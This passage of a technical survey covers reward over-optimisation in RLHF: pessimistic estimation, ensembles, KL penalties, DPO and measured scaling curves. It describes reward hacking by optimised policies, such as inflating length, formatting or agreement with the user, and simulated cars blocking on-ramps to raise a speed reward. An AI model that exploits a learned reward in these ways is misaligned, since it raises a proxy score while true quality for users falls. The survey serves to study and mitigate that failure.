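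Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N can achieve the best possible regret under a strict form of coverage if N is chosen well, but that it gets worse once N is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many responses and uses rejection sampling to limit how much more likely it is than the reference policy to return any given response. It achieves the best possible regret up to constants and does not get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

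A developer might check a reward model by its correlation with true quality instead of its squared error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that this can be just as misleading. In one of its examples, a traffic simulator rewards a few self-driving cars for raising the average speed of all vehicles. Under normal driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys. After optimisation, the cars block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps never move.

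They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's responses, and measure each reward in standard deviations on those responses. If a policy raises the learned reward by g, it raises the true reward by at least

(g − √(1 − r²) · s)/r, where s² = c(π) − 1.

The quantity s² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. The derivation starts by writing the standardised learned reward as r times the true one plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W. On the reference policy's responses, W has mean zero and variance one, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again implies that its average on the new policy's responses is at most s. Rearranging gives the bound.

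With r = 0.9 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.63 if s is 1. If s is 3, the bound is −0.34, so the policy could be worse than the reference policy despite the high correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead optimises for the worst true reward that has the given correlation. For standardised rewards this gives a tighter bound,

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(s² − g²),

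which guarantees 0.90 instead of 0.63 in the first case but is almost the same in the second, at −0.33. Both bounds require the correlation r, which developers can estimate only if they know the true reward for a sample of responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on s in five environments, including RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. In the RLHF environment, the median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the starting policy, 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty, and 16.94 with the penalty. The penalty prevented a large loss but improved only slightly on the starting policy.

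### Pessimism for large models

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not apply directly to neural reward models. A large network has no confidence set that is both valid and small enough to be useful, so practical methods need another measure of uncertainty.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to treat the network's final activations as fixed features and calculate √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) for each response, after subtracting a reference vector. For LLaMA 7B, M is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that developers need to invert only once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind as lightweight because it uses only the last layer's embeddings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives its regularisation in a similar way. Its method compresses the reward model's features towards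 a standard Gaussian distribution, and the paper argues that, for a linear reward, the regularisation is equivalent to optimising the worst case over a confidence set. These methods cannot detect errors in the features. If the network gives a strange response nearly the same activations as a familiar one, the calculated uncertainty will be low.

**Ensembles.** Another option is to train several reward models and penalise responses on which their scores disagree. The behaviour-supported regularisation paper describes two versions, one that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score and one that uses the lowest score. Suppose five models give one response scores between 1.8 and 2.2, with an average of 2.0, and give another 4.0, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 3.5, with an average of 2.4. The second response has the higher average, but subtracting half the variance or using the lowest score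 would favour the first.

Some of the disagreement between the models is meaningless unless their scores have a common zero. Subtracting each model's score for a shared reference response gives them one, which serves the same purpose as v.

An ensemble also needs a source of variation. Five linear heads trained on the same frozen features and the same comparisons would all reach the same weights, because the likelihood has only one maximum. In the running example, all five would estimate the length weight at +0.1, so their spread would be zero even though the standard error is 0.2. Training each head on a random resample of the comparisons would reveal the uncertainty, but there is still about a 16% chance that all five would give length a positive weight, in which case the lowest score would still favour longer responses.

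*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier research showing that ensembles of large networks are more robust to optimisation when their members start from separately pretrained models than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles do not eliminate the problem, because all the members share some errors. For example, if the longer response were also the more accurate one in every training pair, all the models could learn to reward length, and their agreement would be little evidence that annotators prefer longer responses.

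**Adversarial training.** A third approach looks for overestimated responses and lowers their scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first fit a reward model in the usual way. They then repeatedly draw 64 responses to each prompt, select the one with the highest score, and adjust the reward model to reduce

(average score of the selected responses − average score of the reference policy's responses) + w · (training loss on the human choices),

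where w is a positive weight. The first part lowers the scores of the responses that an optimiser would choose. The training loss prevents the model from lowering scores that the human choices support.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia 1B for both the policy and the reward model. A larger language model judged how often the policy's summaries were better than human ones:

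| Reward model | KL penalty in policy training | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, quality collapsed under the ordinary reward model but not under the pessimistic one. The pessimistic policy moved very far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, so distance alone does not make a policy bad. However, its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic approach scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative.

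The method also raised the best-of-N win rate, from 32.0% to 39.2% at N = 64 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at N = 128. The ordinary model's win rate never fell as N rose from 16 to 128, so the method had no visible over-optimisation to prevent in this range. Some of the improvement may therefore have another cause, such as the additional training.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with an exact solution, regret relative to any covered best-of-N policy shrinks as 1/√n. Their coverage coefficient compares the error in a policy's advantage over the reference policy with the error on the training pairs. The printed definition divides by the mean squared error without taking a square root, which would make the coefficient infinite whenever the model can represent rewards arbitrarily close to the truth. With the square root, the coefficient for a linear reward with unconstrained weights equals u(π) with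 v set to the reference policy's average features. The guarantee then depends on the same coverage as the one for Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, but it requires an exact solution, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

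## Does staying close to the starting policy make the plain estimate safe?

The plain estimate can fail badly when a policy maximises learned reward alone, but developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. If the penalty is strong and the comparisons represent the reference policy's responses well, reward errors reduce the policy's performance very little, and the reduction shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. This protection weakens very quickly as the penalty gets weaker, and it applies to performance measured as reward minus the penalty, not to reward alone.

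### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training maximises

J_β(π) = average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The divergence is also an average under π, so the two terms combine into

J_β(π) = β · average under π of log[π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define the policy π_β(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

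The divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the unique best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their rewards are 2.8, 1.7 and 0.9 as before. With β = 1, the best policy's probabilities are 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. With β = 0.5, they are 0.82, 0.14 and 0.05. As β falls towards zero, A's probability approaches one.

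If the reward is linear, then log π_β(y) = log π₀(y) + θ·φ(y)/β − log Z. This is again a log-linear model, with weights θ/β and a fixed offset, log π₀(y), from the reference policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) defines its class of policies this way. When β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, π_β is Luce's choice rule.

### Why small errors cost so little

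By the last formula, the loss from using any other policy π is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). Recent proofs rely on this identity, including those in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) and, for two-player games, *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026).

Now let π̂ be the best policy for a learned reward r̂, and let e = r̂ − r be the error. Then π̂ is π_β reweighted by exp(e/β). Consider the policies in between, π_s, which reweight π_β by exp(s·e) for s between 0 and 1/β. The divergence KL(π_s ‖ π_β) grows at the rate s · Var_s(e), where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error over the responses of π_s. Adding this up along the path gives

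loss = β ∫ s · Var_s(e) ds = V/(2β),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/β and V is a weighted average of the variances along the path. For small errors, V is close to the variance over π_β's own responses. An error with standard deviation 0.1 therefore costs about 0.005/β.

The loss depends on the square of the error because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy is almost as good as the best one. Without the penalty, the objective has no such flat region, and the policy that maximises it switches entirely from one response to another as soon as their estimated rewards cross.

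For a linear reward, the error in the weights is of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order 1/n. Suppose each compared pair consists of two independent draws from a policy close to π_β, and the choices are nearly even. The large-sample covariance of the weights then gives an average loss of about

d/(βn).

With two features and 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.0002/β. With 4,096 features and 300,000 comparisons, it is 0.014/β.

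In the running example, the compared responses differed in length by about 10 words. If the reference policy produced them, its response lengths have a standard deviation of about 7 words. Suppose these lengths are normally distributed and the length weight is again estimated at +0.1 instead of −0.1. With β = 0.1, the trained policy's responses are on average only about one word longer than the best policy's, whereas the same mistake added 1,000 words without a penalty.

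If the compared pairs had similar lengths but the reference policy's own lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the same error instead puts the trained policy 0.02/β below the best policy. The best policy is only 0.005/β better than the reference policy, so the trained policy is 0.015/β worse than the reference policy. A larger β reduces this harm but does not remove it, because the possible gain shrinks at the same rate. When the penalty is strong, the best policy gains about Var(r)/(2β) over the reference policy, and the error reduces that gain by about Var(e)/(2β), where both variances are over the reference policy's responses. The plain estimate therefore improves on the reference policy only if the error varies less than the true reward.

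### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues give the name greedy sampling to the plain method, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the best penalised policy for it, with no adjustment for uncertainty. As in their function-class bound, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward is one of N candidates. For an existing dataset, their Theorem 4 guarantees a penalised loss of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − η, if

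n ≥ 6C · (1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/η)/ε.

(Most of this literature writes η for 1/β.) The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all prompts and pairs of responses, of

π₀(A)π₀(B) / (μ₁(A)μ₂(B)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions that produced the first and second responses in the data. C equals 1 if both responses came from the reference policy. It is infinite if the reference policy can write a response that the data-collection process never could. The printed definition uses the empirical distributions, which would make C infinite for almost any language-model dataset, but the proof needs only the distributions behind them.

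The proof begins with a version of the second-order bound, which involves the squared error on the responses of some policy between π_β and π̂. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, every such policy gives each response at most e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. The mean squared error on this policy's responses is therefore at most e^(1/β) times that on the reference policy's responses, which is in turn at most C times that on the data. The function-class bound then shows that the error on the data shrinks as 1/n. Only one response in each pair changes distribution in the first comparison, so e^(1/β) would be enough in place of e^(2/β). Because of slips in the function-class bound, the constant 6 should be several times larger.

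Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage. But the single policy is the reference policy, and covering it also covers every candidate for the best policy, up to a factor of e^(1/β).

This requirement explains why the guarantee does not contradict the four-response failure, in which nobody had compared the best response with anything. If the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability, C is infinite. A penalty with β = 1 does not make the plain estimate safe there. The penalised loss after the misleading choice is 0.60, and more comparisons of the same kind would not reduce it. If the reference policy instead produced the two good responses as rarely as they appeared in the data, the loss would be small, but only because the best penalised policy would hardly ever choose them either.

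The online version collects choices during training. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, an annotator chooses between them, and the algorithm refits the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the total penalised loss over T rounds grows as log T, whereas the usual rate without a penalty is √T. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32.

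Algorithms of this kind usually need optimism, a bonus for uncertain responses that makes the policy keep trying them. Here the penalty has a similar effect, because the policy never gives a response less than e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling converged about as fast as two optimistic versions, though its total loss was slightly higher. It also converged with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, the weakest penalty they tested.

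Their bound also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising after a model has fitted all the earlier ones, and which can be very large for flexible models. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a bound without it. The squared error in round t is at most of order e^(2/β)/t, ignoring logarithmic factors, and summing 1/t over the rounds again gives logarithmic growth. In the paper's comparison of the two methods, greedy sampling has the better bound when the penalty is strong, and optimism has the better bound when it is weak.

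### What happens as the penalty weakens

Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of comparisons in Theorem 4 by about 660 million, or by about 81,000 if e^(1/β) replaces e^(2/β). Part of this growth reflects a real danger, which the earlier example illustrates. In that example, one response in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2, while the rest correctly score 1.

| β | Share of flawed responses after training | Loss predicted from the error variance under π₀ | Actual penalised loss |
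|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.002 | 1.26 |

The second-order approximation works for β = 1 and fails completely for β = 0.1, where the reweighting multiplies the odds of the flawed response by 22,000. (The last loss exceeds 1 because it includes the KL penalty.)

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows that the plain estimate can't avoid it in the worst case. Suppose the true reward is 0 for every response, and the only other candidate reward function differs by giving 1 to a single response, which the reference policy writes with probability e^(−1/β). Both candidates fit the data equally well until that response appears in a comparison, which takes about e^(1/β)/2 comparisons on average. If the fit returns the wrong candidate, the trained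 policy gives the rare response half the time. For β = 0.1, the response appears about once in 11,000 comparisons, and the loss from the wrong fit is 0.43.

### What pessimism adds

A pessimistic method would assign the unseen response a low reward and avoid this loss. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine how well such a method can do when annotators give noisy ratings instead of choices. For S prompts with A possible responses each, their algorithm lowers each average rating by an amount proportional to 1/√(number of ratings) and then applies the usual reweighting. Let C* be the largest value of π_β(y)/π₀(y). Apart from constants and logarithms, the penalised loss is at most

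SAC*/(βn) if β is above √(SAC*/n), and √(SAC*/n) otherwise.

They prove matching lower bounds for both cases. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, C* = 10 and a million ratings, the boundary between the cases is β = 0.1. The loss is about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, and weakening the penalty further does not increase the loss.

The factor e^(1/β) no longer appears, although C* can be that large when good responses are very rare. If the reference policy gives a response with the highest reward 10% of the time, C* is at most 10 for any β.

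The same rate holds for human choices. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove a pessimistic bound of order 1/(βn) for Bradley-Terry data. Its factor of e^B, where B is the range of the rewards, does not grow as β shrinks. Their method also lets annotators protect their privacy by randomly reversing some answers. If they reverse 27% of them, a million choices count in the bound as about 210,000 unaltered ones.

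In problems with several steps, pessimism also removes an exponential factor from the bound on the data needed. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action and revises the estimate after each recorded step. Without pessimism, their bound on the data needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε but contains a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) for H steps, which is about 10 trillion for five steps and β = 1. Their pessimistic version keeps the 1/ε rate without this factor.

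Some methods reverse the penalty and use KL(π₀ ‖ π). Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, show that the best policy is then

π(y) = β π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, this policy with β = 0.1 gives the worse one 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. Zhao and colleagues prove that pessimism again needs only about 1/ε samples if the data cover the best policy, and that the slower 1/ε² rate returns when the penalty is weak.

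The plain estimate works without pessimism when the data are broad enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for it in games where two policies compete for the annotator's preference, whereas an earlier pessimistic analysis gave 1/√n. This result requires data that cover each player's equilibrium policy against every policy the opponent might use.

### Reward without the penalty

Users benefit from the true reward of a response, whatever its divergence from the reference policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, relate the two measures. If π* has the highest true reward, their result implies

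true reward lost ≤ penalised loss + β · KL(π* ‖ π₀).

Suppose π* always gives one response to which the reference policy assigns probability p. The divergence is then log(1/p), or 13.8 if p is one in a million. If the penalised loss is K/(βn) for some constant K, the β that minimises the total makes it

2√(K log(1/p)/n),

and the rate is 1/√n again. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise notes that earlier analyses of KL-penalised algorithms still needed on the order of 1/ε² samples when they measured performance by reward alone.

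For the plain estimate, K contains e^(1/β), so the guarantee becomes useless when β falls below about 1/log n. With a million comparisons, this threshold is 0.072. If the one-in-a-million response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the best penalised policy at this β gives the good response only half the time, so it misses half the possible reward even with a perfect reward model.

The fast rates also assume that training finds the best penalised policy for every prompt. Li and colleagues analyse training on n prompts for which the true rewards are known. Under their more realistic coverage condition, the bound on the penalised loss shrinks only as 1/√n. A shortage of prompts could therefore matter more than errors in the reward.

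### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π_β also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), finds the policy π that maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood with

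log-odds of A over B = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)].

In the example with β = 1, A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.53 and B's falls from 0.3 to 0.27. The log ratios are 0.98 and −0.12, and their difference is the true reward difference, 1.1.

If the reward model and the policy can both represent any function, DPO and two-stage training give the same policy from the same data. DPO is then equivalent to the plain estimate and has the same weaknesses. For instance, if A wins every comparison with B and neither appears elsewhere, the fitted reward gap is again infinite, and B's probability falls towards zero whatever the value of β. Two-stage training has the same problem, but it lets developers bound or shrink the rewards before they optimise the policy.

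The methods differ when the model classes are restricted. Nika and colleagues compare a linear reward with d_R features and a log-linear policy with d_P features. Ignoring coverage terms and logarithms, their bounds on the penalised loss are

√(d_R/n) for two-stage learning and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 4,096 features in both and β = 0.1, the two are equal at about 410,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that two-stage learning does better with little data or a simple reward, and that DPO does better with a lot of data. They expect the first case to be common in sequential problems, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

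The supposed advantage of DPO on large datasets is probably an artefact of the proofs, whose bound for two-stage learning is first order in the reward error. If the policy class contains the best penalised policy for every learned reward, the second-order argument gives two-stage learning a loss of order d_R/(βn) as well. Which method does better then depends on the numbers of features at every large sample size.

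Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that no linear function matches, where the best linear fit has an error of up to a. Two-stage learning then loses up to 2a more, however much data there is. For DPO, the extra loss is at most of order β · KL(π′ ‖ π_β), where π′ is the best policy in the log-linear class. They argue that developers can shrink this loss by reducing β, but this assumes that the divergence stays bounded. As β shrinks, π_β concentrates on the best responses, which can make the divergence grow as fast as 1/β. The quantity β · KL(π′ ‖ π_β) equals the penalised reward that π′ loses relative to π_β, and it vanishes as β falls only if the class contains policies that are close to optimal for the true reward.

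A later comparison, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), finds that neither two-stage learning nor DPO is always better. With exact optimisation, either can do better, depending on whether the reward class or the policy class fails to contain the truth. If the two classes are equivalent and both fail to contain it, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training can outperform either method. For limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a case where the true reward depends on only a few features and two-stage learning needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

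## How far can a learned reward be optimised before true quality stops rising?

If the errors in a learned reward are independent of true quality and rarely extreme, stronger optimisation keeps raising true quality, though by less than it raises the learned reward. True quality falls when the errors are heavy-tailed, or when they depend on features the policy can change, such as length. The number of comparisons also limits the possible improvement.

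Most studies of this question, like the experiments described earlier, use a large reward model to provide the gold reward. They optimise a learned reward, called the proxy reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the true reward of a random response has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. If a developer draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, its proxy reward averages 3.5 and its true reward only 1.8. The proxy reward averages 3.5 because the highest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2. The true reward contributes half of the proxy's variance, so it accounts for half of a high proxy reward on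 average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal rewards and errors. If a response's proxy reward is x above average, its true reward is above average by an expected

x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

The winner's true reward is lower than its proxy reward, but it still rises as more responses are sampled. With 10,000 responses instead of 100, the winner's proxy reward rises to 5.4 and its true reward to 2.7. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

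Independent error is even less harmful under a KL penalty. The best penalised policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(true/β) × exp(error/β). If the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. The policy therefore gets the same average true reward as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β, and the error only adds to its KL divergence from the reference policy. In the normal example with β = 0.5, the average true reward and the average error both rise by 2.

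This argument requires the average of exp(error/β) to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a similar theorem. The true reward grows without limit as β shrinks if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

### Errors that make true quality fall

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. If a policy makes such responses a million times more common, or one in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by 1.5 and the KL divergence is only 0.013. If the policy instead makes errors above a million occur in one response in a million, the average proxy reward rises by the same amount and the KL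 divergence is only 0.00003.

A policy this close to the reference policy can have only a slightly higher average true reward than the reference. If the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of K can raise its average by at most √(2K), which is 0.16 in one case and 0.007 in the other. Kwa and colleagues named their paper after this failure and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They proved that the failure is possible with any heavy-tailed proxy reward, although training may not find a policy that fails this way.

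A developer can also keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the average for all responses as the threshold rises, so any improvement at moderate thresholds disappears.

Light-tailed errors can cause a fall too, if they depend on the true reward. In an example from the same paper, the true reward is standard normal. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, those more than 1 from the mean, and adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, responses that score at least 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of them are ordinary responses with a lucky error. (The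 paper gives the limit for very high thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, because the ordinary responses that need the least luck are those with a true reward near 1.)

For language models, a more familiar cause is a feature that the reward model overpays. Return to the annotators who value accuracy at 1.0 per point and length at −0.1 per hundred words, and suppose the learned length weight is +0.1. Half of the reference policy's responses have accuracy 2 and half have accuracy 3. Their lengths are normal with a standard deviation of 100 words and unrelated to accuracy. The best penalised policy then changes as follows:

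| β | Extra words | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 51 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

At first the policy mostly learns to give the more accurate responses. Once nearly all its responses have accuracy 3, only length can still raise the proxy reward, and every extra word lowers the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe exploiting surface features as the most common form of reward hacking. Their examples include excessive length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user.

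In the table, average length rises by 0.1/β hundred words, which is the covariance of length with the learned reward, divided by β. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such covariances predict how a policy changes when developers edit its reward model. They altered how strongly a reward model rewarded headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, then continued training from six existing policies. Before each run, they calculated the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. These covariances predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast agreed across the six policies, and explained 82% of the standardised change after 200 steps. The analysis left out two of the eight altered reward models, under which many responses ran to the length limit. In a separate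 test, the change in behaviour levelled off at about half the size that 1/β implies.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens and for text from a Llama chat model looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the random samples was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the ones they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If they are, the declines that other researchers have measured probably come from dependence between error and quality.

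### Curves measured against a gold reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured such declines in 2022. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

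For best-of-N, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N draws its density is N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 3.6 for N = 100 and 10 for N = 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for positive constants that depend on the proxy, the gold reward followed

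d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

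Independent normal noise cannot produce these peaks, because it only scales down the gold reward. The paper attributes the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data, and gives the example of a proxy that learned to favour longer answers because longer answers were better in that data. The constant b fell smoothly as the proxy models grew, so the gold reward declined more slowly with larger proxies.

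More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but no simple formula described the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward achieved at a given distance from the reference policy, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty made the gold reward settle sooner, much as stopping the training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The finding is compatible with the guarantees for KL-penalised training, which rely on the policy staying close to the reference but do not show that a penalty is the best way to keep it there.

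Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL budget chosen for one method does not suit the other. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate proxy reward to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that replace its logistic loss. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

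Win rates generally rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. When the constraint was loose, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as their best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so these data don't show which formula is right.

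Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which don't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses nobody compared. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and annotators choose A once and B once. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the DPO loss. A policy that gives each of them 5%, and the remaining 90% to a response nobody compared, fits as well as one that uses only A and B. In the experiments, the policy's accuracy at predicting preferences had almost no relation to its win rate for DPO and SLiC, so developers could not have used that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

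### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from their model of independent normal rewards, introduced earlier to explain why more comparisons help so slowly. Each response has mean reward μ and standard deviation s, and it suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without any information about the rewards. A policy that has seen M comparisons and whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K can then beat it by at most

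s · √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part of the bound follows from the formula for the best penalised policy. Under any policy, the average of a reward r minus β times the KL divergence is at most β log Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. Take r to be the reward minus μ. It is normal with mean zero, so β log Z is s²/(2β), and the policy's advantage is at most

βK + s²/(2β).

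This bound holds for every positive β and is smallest at β = s/√(2K), where it equals s√(2K). Best-of-N can come close to this bound: for N = 100, the bound is 2.7s, and best-of-N with a perfect reward model would give 2.5s.

For the data part, recall that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Let W be the largest advantage over μ among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is above average. No policy can have an expected advantage greater than the average of W. Since e^(W/β) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(r/β) over these responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(s²/(2β²)). Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality, the average of W is at most

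β log(1 + 2pM) + s²/(2β).

This is the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of β completes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues show that the bound has the right order by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. If annotators make no mistakes, these comparisons rank all the responses, and a policy can choose the best one that suits the prompt from a random subset small enough to respect the KL limit. When both K and p√(2M) are large, the policy's advantage is about s√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The square root inside the logarithm halves it, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The result has the same form with Bradley-Terry noise.

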